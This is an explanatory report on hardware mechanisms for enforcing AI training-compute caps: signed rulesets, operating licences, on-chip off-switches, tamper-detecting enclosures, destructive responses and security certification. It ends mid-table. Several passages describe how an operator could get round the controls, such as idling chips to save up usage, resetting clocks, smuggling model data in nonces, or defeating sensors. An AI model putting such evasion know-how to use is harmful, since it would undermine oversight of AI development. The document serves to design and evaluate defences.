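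A message that changes the list of approvers needs enough signatures from the existing list. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* similarly requires the current owner or the manufacturer to endorse a new owner's keys. A chip that has been in storage may have missed several changes to the list. If approver B has replaced a stolen key since then, the stored chip still accepts the stolen key and rejects the new one. It has to process each change of approvers in order before it can accept the latest ruleset. Until it does, a thief could use B's old key on it, together with signatures from two other approvers. An operating licence helps because a chip coming out of storage will not have a current one.

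### Why an update needs a licence behind it

Signature and version checks control which updates a chip accepts, but they cannot make the company install one. Enforcing a rule therefore also requires operating licences, each of which specifies a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator when its licence expires or when the installed firmware is older than the minimum version.

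The timeline below assumes that licences last 90 days and that the company, expecting a stricter rule, renews them all the day before the approvers sign it.

| Day | What happens | Cap on the company's chips |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The company renews every licence until day 89, with minimum version 7 | 10^26 |
| 0 | The approvers sign version 8, and all new licences require it | 10^26 |
| 87 | The company finishes a third 29-day run at the old cap | 10^26 |
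| 89 | The licences expire and the chips stop | No computation allowed |
| 90 | The company installs version 8 and receives new licences | 10^25 |

The delay would be shorter if the company could not choose when to renew. If expiry dates were spread evenly over the 90 days, its licences would have 45 days left on average. The company could complete one run at the old cap in about 36 days, using whichever chips still had valid licences, but it could not finish a second. The issuer should therefore refuse early renewals. It could also switch to 10-day licences as soon as the approvers scheduled a vote, which would leave too little time for even one run. Version 8 would need a rule for runs that have already passed the new cap.

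Aarne and Petrie propose putting an expiry date in the ruleset itself, which has a similar effect without a licence server. But the approvers must then sign again before every deadline, even when nothing has changed, whereas a server can renew licences automatically.

### Clocks, saved-up time and air gaps

A chip can enforce a 90-day limit only if it can measure 90 days. A real-time clock needs a battery to keep running when the chip has no power, and the chip's owner can try to slow or reset the clock. If the owner could set it back to day 1, expired licences would become valid again. The chip can limit this by storing the latest date in any signed message it has accepted and never letting its clock go back past that date.

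A counter of working cycles needs no battery, but it measures use instead of time. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could save up usage by secretly leaving chips idle. Suppose the company keeps 40,000 spare chips, each with 90 days of unused working time under version 7. A year after the approvers lower the cap, those chips could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would show that the chips had been idle. A calendar expiry date would be a stronger remedy, but it would again require a clock.

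Some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons. Licences can still reach them, because the chip checks a licence's signature, not how it arrived. An employee could carry licences in on a storage device, or the data centre could use a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. New licences could then arrive every day without letting anyone send model weights out through the same connection. A one-way connection works for licences that depend on a clock, but not for a scheme in which the chip must first send out a nonce.

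### Where the check could sit

The check can sit in four main places, and the choice determines how soon a scheme could start and how hard it would be to bypass.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | Quick to deploy | Proprietary design that outsiders cannot easily audit |
| Separate guarantee processor | Small and open to audit | An owner may try to detach it if the factory did not build it in |
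| Network card | Easy to replace, with a view of traffic between servers | No view of work that stays within a server or rack |
| Thousands of blocks in the chip | An attacker must defeat nearly all of them | Long development, and control limited to allowing or stopping work |

New firmware could enforce rules on existing GPUs without any new hardware. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small processors that could run it, and the one that communicates with the driver can access everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. The firmware could require a regularly renewed licence, and an auditor could grant each renewal only after seeing evidence that the previous period's work had followed the rules. However, the chip's maker would have to sign the firmware, and physical attacks can defeat secure boot on chips without special protection.

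A separate guarantee processor would be easier to trust because its design could be published and outsiders could check scans of randomly chosen chips against it. Rival states could go further and each supply one of three processors, with the device following any two that agree. Petrie and Aarne warn that a compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. They estimate designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, not counting the enclosure or the software that detects forbidden work.

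They consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify, since data centres can already buy it from a different company than the GPU. Amazon uses its own cards to enforce security boundaries between customers. In one of Nvidia's current designs, 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over separate links that bypass the network cards. This matters less for a training cap, because at the speed assumed earlier those 72 GPUs would need about 110 years to perform 10^26 operations, so any run near the cap would have to send data between racks. But the card would be a poor place to enforce a rule about what a few dozen chips may do with a finished model.

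### Thousands of small off-switches

An attacker needs to disable only one component, the guarantee processor, to defeat the scheme on a chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block also does a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

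A block starts with a usage allowance of zero every time the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

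The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years, there would be about 3.65 trillion old licences. The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 1 in 10^26. Petrie gives 1 in 10^25 because of an error in multiplying the number of licences. The nonce alone does not stop the owner from building up allowance on an idle chip, but the owner would have to keep the chip powered, since switching it off resets the allowance.

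Petrie's security argument is that an attacker would have to disable the blocks across the chip without damaging the useful circuits next to them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weak point. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of safely bypassing any given block, and the attempts were independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use around 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

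This argument holds for physical attacks on individual blocks, but not for a flaw that all the blocks share. If an invalid licence could increase the allowance of one block, it could probably do the same in the other 9,999. Petrie therefore recommends several independently designed kinds of block on each chip. One kind uses no cryptography and requires 50 bits from a 10,000-bit secret that the block shares with the authoriser. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker who had recorded all of them might know half the secret. Guessing the rest of a typical licence would still take about a year at one guess a second.

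The design has other limits. Hardware takes years to develop, and Petrie does not report a prototype. A faulty block could stop a legitimate chip from working. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences, or about a gigabyte across the company's 100,000 chips. Nonces are random numbers, which look just like encrypted data, so a security officer inspecting them could not tell whether someone had hidden part of a model among them. But blocks whose real nonces never reached the authoriser would eventually stop working, which would limit how much anyone could smuggle out this way.

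A block counts only its own operations, which is its most important limit for the training cap. The count does not show whether those operations belong to one run of 10^26 operations or to 100 smaller runs, so a block cannot enforce the cap by itself. It would work better as protection for a guarantee processor. The authoriser could require a fresh attestation from the guarantee processor before licensing the blocks, so a company that cut the processor out would lose the use of the chip.

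### When the check itself is wrong

All of these designs assume that the chip checks signatures correctly. In early 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a signature-checking flaw in several generations of AMD processors. It let someone with administrator access load unofficial microcode (low-level instructions that control a processor). AMD repaired the flaw with firmware updates.

AMD's flaw could be exploited without stealing the company's signing key or persuading an employee to misuse it. A similar flaw in a flexHEG device would let a forged update pass as easily under 5-of-5 approval as under 3-of-5, and it would affect every chip of the same design. The attacker would be the chip's owner, who would not want to install the repair, so the authoriser would have to raise the minimum version in new licences. That would fail if the same faulty code checked the licences.

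The check therefore needs more protection than the rules do. Engineers can keep it small and prove mathematically that it meets its specification. They can also have two teams write separate versions and require both to agree. The part in fixed boot code needs the most care, since no update can repair it. For this reason, OpenTitan keeps that code as simple as possible and puts everything else in a layer the manufacturer can replace.

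### Signature algorithms fixed in silicon

The check can also fail if someone breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. Most devices today use RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or ECDSA, which depends on a problem involving elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems and calculate a private key from the public one. With the approvers' private keys, an attacker could sign rules for every chip.

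Fixed boot code and circuits cannot switch to another algorithm in an update, as software can, and a spare key does not help if it uses the same broken algorithm. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new features to the leading chip designs takes one to four years, and that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier work for roughly three to four years after its launch. A designer choosing an algorithm at the end of 2026 therefore needs it to stay secure into the 2030s.

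Newer algorithms also carry risks. SIKE was a candidate for an American standard in post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches of chips limits the damage if a key is stolen. It gives only partial protection against an attacker who can factor RSA keys, because part of the work of factoring can be shared across many keys of the same size.

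Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set 2035 as the target for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and a chip whose design starts now could still be in use close to that date. Caliptra, OpenTitan and Petrie's main design all use ECDSA. It would be unwise to design a new AI chip that relies on ECDSA alone.

Caliptra and OpenTitan already support ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024. OpenTitan's fixed boot code requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on the manufacturer's layer, unless a setting fixed in the chip turns the ML-DSA check off. When both checks are on, an attacker has to break both algorithms. A chip that accepted either signature would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

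The extra signatures are large but manageable for rule changes. In Caliptra, an ECDSA signature takes 96 bytes and an ML-DSA signature 4,627 bytes, so five approvers using both would add about 24 kilobytes to an update. Size is a bigger problem for Petrie's security blocks. With 1,000 on each chip, one round of licences for the company's 100,000 chips would grow from about 10 gigabytes to more than 460. Petrie suggests making only some of the blocks quantum-resistant, which would reduce that total.

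Caliptra also supports LMS, a post-quantum method whose security depends only on a hash function. Its signatures take 1,620 bytes and its public keys 48. In Caliptra's version, each key can sign only 32,768 times. That would be ample for approvers who sign a few updates a year, but a licence server issuing 2,300 licences a second, the rate calculated earlier for the company's chips, would use up a key in 14 seconds. LMS also makes backups risky, because the signer must never use the same part of a key twice and a restored backup may not show which parts have already been used.

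Chips already in data centres are harder to protect. If their fixed boot code checks only ECDSA signatures, later firmware can add an ML-DSA check to everything that loads after it. But an attacker who could forge those signatures would replace that firmware with a version without the new check.

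## Choosing an enclosure and a response to tampering

Signature checks protect the rules only while the chip works as designed. The company with 100,000 chips could open a chip and cut out the guarantee processor, or read the key that signs attestations. The secure enclosure has to prevent this tampering or at least reveal it, and whether revealing it is enough depends on the adversary.

### Leaving traces or reacting in time

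A tamper-evident enclosure can be enough against a covert adversary. For this kind of enclosure, Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting methods from the monitoring of nuclear materials, such as seals and round-the-clock cameras. Data centres typically have such cameras already. The enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it should be quicker to develop. Seals are imperfect, and intruders could apparently defeat some Cold War designs, but defeating seals unnoticed on enough chips to lift the training cap would be much harder.

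Against an overt adversary, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the intruder reaches anything useful. The time available starts with the first disturbance the sensors can detect, and in that time the enclosure must take a reading, identify it as abnormal and complete its response. For example, if a tool took five seconds to get from the enclosure wall to the circuits, a sensor that needed seven seconds for each reading would be too slow, however sensitive it was.

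### How the sensors work

The standard sensor in high-security devices is a conductive mesh, a layer of fine wires around the protected parts, spaced so closely that a tool can hardly get through without disturbing one. A circuit can measure the mesh's resistance, which rises if a wire breaks and falls if two wires touch. It can also measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring wires to hold charge between them. Capacitance depends on the wires' spacing and the material around them, so a hole or a metal object can change it even if every wire stays intact.

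A mesh is hard to make and to extend around a whole server, and nobody can open it for a repair and reseal it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tests an alternative that uses radio waves. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so its strength at each frequency depends on the exact arrangement of the contents. The device stores a reference measurement and compares every later one with it.

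At each frequency, Staat and colleagues calculate d = 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²), where a is the current signal strength and b the reference. The value of d is 0 if the signal strength hasn't changed and 0.2 if it has fallen to half the reference. The device averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

Other sensors detect narrower kinds of attack. A light sensor can detect that a case has been opened, because the inside should be dark when it is closed. Voltage sensors detect brief disturbances in the power supply that can make a processor skip or miscalculate a step. Electronic Specifier's *The importance of anti-tamper solutions in an era of evolving security threats* notes that rapid heating or cooling can cause similar faults without any contact with the supply lines, so secure devices often monitor temperature too. An accelerator gets hot in normal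 use, which is one reason to measure how fast the temperature changes as well as how high it is. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation and lasers, and let many sensors trigger the response independently so that disabling one does not defeat them all.

### Two tests of radio monitoring

Staat and colleagues used a robot to push metal needles through holes drilled in the lid of a case. In an empty box, the radio system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were at least 16 mm deep. They then tested the system on a running server for ten days, using needles 1 mm thick pushed 40 mm deep. They varied the server's workload so that its processor temperature swung by more than 20°C.

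At a threshold that produced no false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. These rates cover only the part of the server that the antennas reached well. The robot could insert a needle at 170 positions, and most of the other 53 were in a poorly covered region that would need more antennas. Detection was also weak close to the walls of the case. Staat and colleagues did not test tools made of plastic or other materials that let radio waves through.

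The system is also slow. One reading took about 0.25 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap radios, and the system averaged ten readings. A result takes 2.5 or 7 seconds if the system waits for ten new readings each time. Staat and colleagues had not optimised for speed, but a mesh that reacts within milliseconds would still be a safer trigger against a fast intruder.

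Moving parts inside the case cause a further problem. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the needle test at 250 positions in a desktop computer, with needles 0.3 mm thick and 20 mm deep. The system detected every needle when it used a very wide band of frequencies (7 GHz). Regulators may not allow a device to use that much spectrum, so the researchers also tried a band of only 20 MHz. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which the system can switch individually between two states to change how radio waves travel inside the case.

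With the panel in random settings and the fan off, the narrow-band system missed about 24% of needles and gave no false alarms. The table shows the results with the fan on.

| Panel setting | When the researchers set the threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

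Tuning the panel helped, but detection is still far too unreliable to trigger a destructive response. At one reading every two seconds, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would mean a false alarm about every 80 seconds. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms in this test but left more than a fifth of the needles undetected. An attacker who knows how the case responds might transmit a signal that hides the intrusion. Changing the panel's secret setting also makes that signal much harder to calculate.

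Neither test used an AI accelerator or liquid cooling. Liquid-cooled racks may have fewer fans to disturb the measurement, but someone would have to test how pumps and flowing coolant affect it.

### Enclosures that generate the key

Meshes and radio systems have to run all the time, so they need a battery whenever the chip is unplugged. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids this. It is a physical structure with tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose, and a circuit can measure those differences to generate a key. If the structure is the enclosure itself, the chip doesn't need to store the key at all:

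1. When the power comes on, a circuit measures the capacitance at many points in the mesh.
2. It converts the pattern of measurements into a key.
3. The device uses that key to decrypt its other keys and data.
4. While the device runs, the same circuit monitors the mesh and erases everything it has decrypted if the measurements change.

If someone drills through the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the device can no longer derive the key. *Secure physical enclosures from covers with tamper-resistance* (2019) reports on 115 flexible covers of this type and describes physical attacks and tests under different environmental conditions. The goal was protection comparable to the third of four levels in an American certification standard.

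Heat and humidity also change the measurements, so the device must correct small errors, which can hide a small hole. Suppose a cover has 1,000 measuring points and the device can correct up to 50 wrong values. If hot weather disturbs 30 of them and a very fine drill disturbs another 10, the device still produces the right key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this conflict between correcting errors and detecting holes a dilemma, and *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) still treats fine drilling as a particular concern.

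Petrie and Aarne point out further limits for AI chips. Generating the key may take seconds, so the enclosure still needs a faster sensor while the chip is running. The key also passes through wires and memory inside the device, and the enclosure must prevent anyone from reaching them without destroying the PUF.

Losing the key may not disable the accelerator, either. If the key protects only the attestation key, the opened chip can no longer prove anything to an inspector, but it can still train models. The key therefore has to protect something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. But one employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware and unlock every opened chip. Calibration values that differ from chip to chip would be better, because a leaked set would work on only one chip, though someone might still leak the procedure for calculating them.

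### Disabling the chip

| Response | Effect | Possible on existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys | The device can no longer attest or decrypt its data | Yes, for keys in an added processor | The accelerator itself is undamaged |
| Blowing fuses across the chip | The chip permanently stops working | No | The chipmaker must design the fuses in |
| Voltage surge | Excess voltage damages critical circuits | Yes | The enclosure must always hold enough charge |
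| Reactive material | Heat or force destroys the chip | Perhaps | Experimental, and potentially dangerous to people |

Erasing keys is the most established response, and commercial hardware security modules already use it. It works well for protecting secrets, because a thief gets a working chip without the data. But an owner who wants to escape the training cap wants the working chip, so a scheme that enforces rules against an overt adversary needs one of the other responses.

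The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues proposed wiping secrets and blowing many microscopic fuses on the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne later described a version with antifuses, which start as gaps in a circuit and become permanent connections under high voltage. The designer spreads thousands or millions of them through the chip and makes the chip depend on a particular pattern of open and connected antifuses. A tamper alarm breaks the pattern by connecting antifuses that should have stayed open. Repairing that many would be very difficult. However, antifuses cannot be added to a chip that was made without them.

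For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne consider a voltage surge a good response to tampering. Capacitors store electric charge during normal operation. When the enclosure detects an intrusion, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage those parts cannot withstand. This method needs only fairly simple extra circuits and no change to the accelerator.

Reactive materials are more experimental. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an August 2024 workshop, lists them as a direction for research and mentions thin layers that release intense heat, materials that expand and shatter the chip, and acid.

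*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials of small explosive charges on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four trials destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three were ineffective or had unclear results. This is weak support for the talk's claim that the method is reliable, although results varied with the arrangement of the charge and a final design would use only the best one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation funded the work, which required permits and licensed staff. Developing a container safe enough for ordinary handling and transport was left to future work. Until someone has built and certified one, this response is unsuitable for a building where technicians work near thousands of chips.

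### Keeping the trigger separate

Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to work separately from the guarantee processor. Separating them makes both easier to design and deploy, and lets different parties make them. Two rival states might each trust the system more if neither had built all of it.

Security is another reason to separate them. The guarantee processor accepts updates, and a forged or faulty update could reach all 100,000 chips. If the processor's firmware controlled the trigger, such an update could switch off the protection everywhere or destroy every chip, and the approvers would also have a kill switch. A safer design would let the enclosure signal the guarantee processor to erase its keys but give the processor no way to fire or disarm the trigger.

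The case for separation is weaker within the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest having protective methods check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study them one at a time. But if any one of three independent sensors can disable a chip, false alarms are about three times as frequent as with a single sensor. Requiring two of the three to agree would avoid most false alarms, but an attacker would then have to blind only two sensors instead of three.

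### Heat, batteries and repairs

Engineers developed most existing tamper protection for devices that use very little power, such as smart cards. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosures around 100,000 of them would have to let up to 120 megawatts through.

The protective layer could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it could not be a mesh on ordinary plastic film, which conducts heat too poorly. Suppose the heat leaves through 1,600 square millimetres, roughly the area of two of the largest chips a factory can print. A plastic film only 0.1 mm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would need a temperature difference of about 375°C to carry the heat, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducts heat 25 times better would need a difference of 15°C.

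The other option is to enclose the cooling plate too. Air cooling then needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. The foam's shape would be part of the radio system's reference measurement, so damage to it could raise an alarm. In a liquid-cooled system, the tubes could pass through a similar barrier. Or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. No coolant would cross the boundary, but the inner loop would probably need its own pump, which nobody could replace without opening the enclosure.

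Staat and colleagues argue that a device must treat even a short loss of power to its sensors as a breach, because someone could have opened it in the meantime. Chips would therefore need batteries during shipping and storage, and a battery is another part that can fail. If a mesh monitor uses one milliwatt (an illustrative figure), 90 days without mains power takes about 2.2 watt-hours, which an AA battery can supply. A radio system that uses one watt would need a thousand times as much. A PUF can protect secrets during shipping without a battery, but it cannot set off a voltage surge while the power is off.

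Repairs conflict with security more directly, because data centres regularly replace faulty chips, cables and memory, but an enclosure is more secure if nobody can reopen it. Larger enclosures make the problem worse because they contain more parts that can fail.

### Chip, tray or rack

A flexHEG enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of several chips, or a whole rack. The table compares these choices for the company's 100,000 chips. The comparison uses three illustrative assumptions: 5% of chips develop a fault each year, each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, and a false alarm destroys every chip in the enclosure.

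| Enclosed unit | Enclosures | Chance of a year without a faulty chip inside | False alarms a year | Chips lost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 95% | 100 | 1 |
| Tray of 4 | 25,000 | 81% | 25 | 4 |
| Rack of 72 | 1,389 | 2.5% | 1.4 | 72 |

A sealed rack of 72 chips would almost certainly have a faulty chip within a year, and an average of 13 would have failed after four years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in a grid like the one Google uses for its AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

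Engineers could develop larger enclosures sooner, because these do not have to fit closely around a particular chip and can use standard rack dimensions. But a successful intruder would gain 72 chips at once, and a larger surface has more places for a flaw. An enclosure around a single chip can be added early in the supply chain, and tampering with logic on the chip would probably take advanced laboratory equipment. However, data leaving the chip is exposed on its way to neighbouring chips, and so is any guarantee processor outside the enclosure.

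Encryption reduces the first of these problems. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. Encrypted links make small enclosures more practical because an intruder who taps a cable between two chips gets only scrambled data, but they do not stop an owner from opening a chip.

The best choice probably depends on who is expected to cheat. For verification, a sealed rack that authorised technicians can open in front of an inspector would be the quickest to introduce. For enforcement against an overt adversary, enclosing single chips or small trays looks better, even though it would take longer to develop, because a breach frees fewer chips and a repair does not require opening a large enclosure. The two can also be combined, with the rack enclosure making it harder to bring tools close to the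 chips.

### What false alarms would cost

If each chip has its own enclosure, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would destroy about 100 of the company's 100,000 chips annually. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, that is a loss of $4 million a year, out of $4 billion for all the chips. Enclosing whole trays or racks would lose the same number of chips on average, but a single false alarm in a rack would destroy about $2.9 million worth.

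Interruptions could cost more than the lost hardware. A hundred alarms a year means one every three or four days, or about eight during a 29-day training run. Suppose each alarm stops all 100,000 chips for half an hour while the operator replaces the lost chip with a spare and restarts from the last saved state. The company would then lose 5 million chip-hours a year, worth $10 million at an assumed $2 an hour. With one enclosure per rack, there would be one or two interruptions a year. This favours large enclosures, unless their extra sensors make false alarms more frequent.

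These averages assume that false alarms are independent. A cooling failure could heat 10,000 chips in one hall at once, and if their temperature sensors triggered destruction, the company would lose $400 million worth of chips. A temperature alarm alone should therefore only pause a chip and perhaps erase keys that an inspector can restore. Destruction should require stronger evidence of an intrusion, such as a broken mesh.

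Showing that false alarms are this rare would also take a large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% a year, a manufacturer would need to run about 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. Staat and colleagues ran one server for ten days without one, which is consistent with a true rate of more than 100 a year. They also chose the threshold after seeing the measurements, which makes their test even weaker evidence about false alarms.

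### Enclosures for AI hardware so far

By late 2026, several groups were working on enclosures for AI hardware, but all the detection rates above come from ordinary computers. TamperSec, the start-up that received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described its product in a recruitment post as combining sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding. In the post, TamperSec claims that the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but it gives no test results. Another team, listed in PL Network's directory, is designing open GPUs that would disable themselves after a violation. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but it gives no results either.

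Security standards already call for more than these prototypes have demonstrated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect AI models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. It also requires shielded racks for some systems, but this shielding mainly stops electromagnetic signals from leaking out and does not detect intruders.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop flexHEG-type hardware, including its enclosure. The programme would end with a mature prototype working in a relevant environment, which industry would then have to turn into a product. For an enclosure, a relevant environment would mean a rack of accelerators running at full power, with coolant flowing and technicians replacing parts nearby.

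## Stating a tamper-resistance claim and having it evaluated

A tamper-resistance claim becomes testable once it specifies what the attacker has and what would count as success. TamperSec's claim to prevent nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips is hard to check because it does not specify an attacker, a budget or a number of chips. The word "tamper-proof" also leaves out these details. They matter because someone with enough money, time and spare chips can probably open any enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best ones available.

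### A claim for the company's 100,000 chips

At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 altered chips would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations, which gives inspectors a long time to find them. The approvers might therefore set the limit at 4,000 and ask the manufacturer to show that an attacker with the resources in this table could not alter that many.

| Part of the claim | For the company with 100,000 chips |
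|---|---|
| Attacker | Its own staff and contractors, including up to 50 hardware specialists |
| Knowledge | Everything about the design except the private keys |
| Access | Unlimited handling of its own chips, including their power, cooling and network connections |
| Time | One year |
| Cost | Up to $100 million, including the value of any chips lost |
| Failure | At least 4,000 chips can run outside the approved ruleset, or some method works on chips nobody has opened |

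The claim has to change with the rule and the expected attacker. If the rule is that a trained model must not leave the chips, even one opened chip has to count as a failure. If the attacker is a state that openly breaks a treaty, the claim has to cover attacks by thousands of specialists with a much larger budget. The manufacturer should also state a false-alarm rate, because an enclosure that destroyed its chip at the slightest vibration would meet the claim but be useless.

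A laboratory won't spend $100 million on a test, so it has to extrapolate from a few attempts. Suppose testers try to open 20 enclosures and every one destroys its chip in time. They can be 95% confident that the methods they tried succeed less than 14% of the time. At a 14% success rate, the company would need about 28,600 attempts to get 4,000 working chips, and would lose about $980 million worth of chips. A small test can therefore support the claim, but only against the methods the testers thought of, and the company has a year to find a better one.

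### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The best-known certificates for tamper-responsive hardware come under FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. This American standard applies to cryptographic modules, including hardware security modules, that protect sensitive but unclassified information. It has four levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
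|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show traces of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover, and seals with individual numbers |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to these requirements, a Level 3 module has to react to tampering at its doors, covers and other openings, and a Level 4 module also has to react when someone drills through a wall. For abnormal temperatures and voltages, a Level 3 manufacturer can either build in a protective reaction or have a laboratory test that such conditions do no harm. Level 4 requires the built-in protection.

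A Level 4 certificate would not be enough for the training cap, because the tamper response it requires is erasing secrets, which leaves the accelerator working. The certificate also gives no estimate of what an attack would cost or how much cheaper a second one would be. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, laboratories use a list of test requirements from an international standard, and the American validation programme can change that list. A common list makes results comparable, but an attacker can try things that are not on it.

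Very few devices have reached Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, and none was an AI accelerator. Fewer may have a current certificate now, possibly none. NIST's *Certificate #4558* and *Certificate #4553*, for IBM's 4770 and 4769 modules, were issued under the older FIPS 140-2 and ran until 21 September 2026. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* explains that every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate was due to move to a historical list on that date. Federal agencies can keep using modules on that list in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. The change in status does not weaken the enclosures. The number of currently certified devices depends on how many have since passed at Level 4 under the new standard, FIPS 140-3.

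Newer products do not necessarily aim that high. In July 2026, Thales announced that its latest security modules for US government agencies had reached FIPS 140-3 Level 3, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Claims made under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, are closer to those in the first table. The manufacturer writes down what the product protects and against whom. A laboratory then looks for the easiest attack that works and scores its difficulty. If the manufacturer disputes the score, a certification body makes the final decision.

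The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes two sets of scoring rules that matter here. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices in protective casings, and ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) covers single chips. (National certification authorities had endorsed both versions when ENISA published them, but the European Commission had not yet adopted them.)

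Each attack gets points for finding it and points for repeating it on another device with written instructions. In the table, "2 + 3" means two points for finding the attack and three for repeating it.

| Factor | Enclosed devices | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0 + 0, a day 1 + 2, a week 2 + 3, a month 3 + 4, longer 5 + 7 | Under an hour 0 + 0, a day 1 + 3, a week 2 + 4, a month 3 + 6, longer 5 + 8, over four months 6 + 10 |
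| Expertise | Layman 0 + 0, proficient 1 + 1, expert 2 + 3, experts in several fields 5 + 6 | Layman 0 + 0, proficient 2 + 2, expert 5 + 4, experts in several fields 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0 + 0, restricted 2 + 2, sensitive 3 + 4 | Public 0 + 0, restricted 2 + 2, sensitive 4 + 3, critical 6 + 5, known to a few individuals 9 for finding |
| Access to samples | Without final firmware 1 + 1, with final firmware 2 + 2, fully operational 4 + 4 (multiplied by 1.5 to 5 if the attack needs several) | Under 10 samples 0 + 0, under 30 1 + 2, under 100 2 + 4, more 3 + 6 |
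| Equipment | None 0 + 0, standard 1 + 2, specialised 3 + 4, bespoke 5 + 6, several bespoke 7 + 8 | The same |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0 + 0, under an hour 1 + 1, under a day 2 + 3, a week or more 4 + 5 | Not scored |
| Special test samples | Not scored | None needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (finding only) |

The total for the easiest attack determines the product's rating, which is the strongest class of attacker it resists.

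| Resists attackers with | Enclosed devices | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–13.5 | 0–15 |
| Basic potential | 14–15.5 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-basic potential | 16–24.5 | 21–24 |
| Moderate potential | 25–34.5 | 25–30 |
| High potential | 35 or more | 31 or more |

Suppose the company's engineers spend three months and ruin six test units before they find a way to open an enclosure and detach the guarantee processor without setting off the alarm. They then write instructions that let one expert do the same to a working chip within a week.

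| Factor | Enclosed devices | Chips |
|---|---|---|
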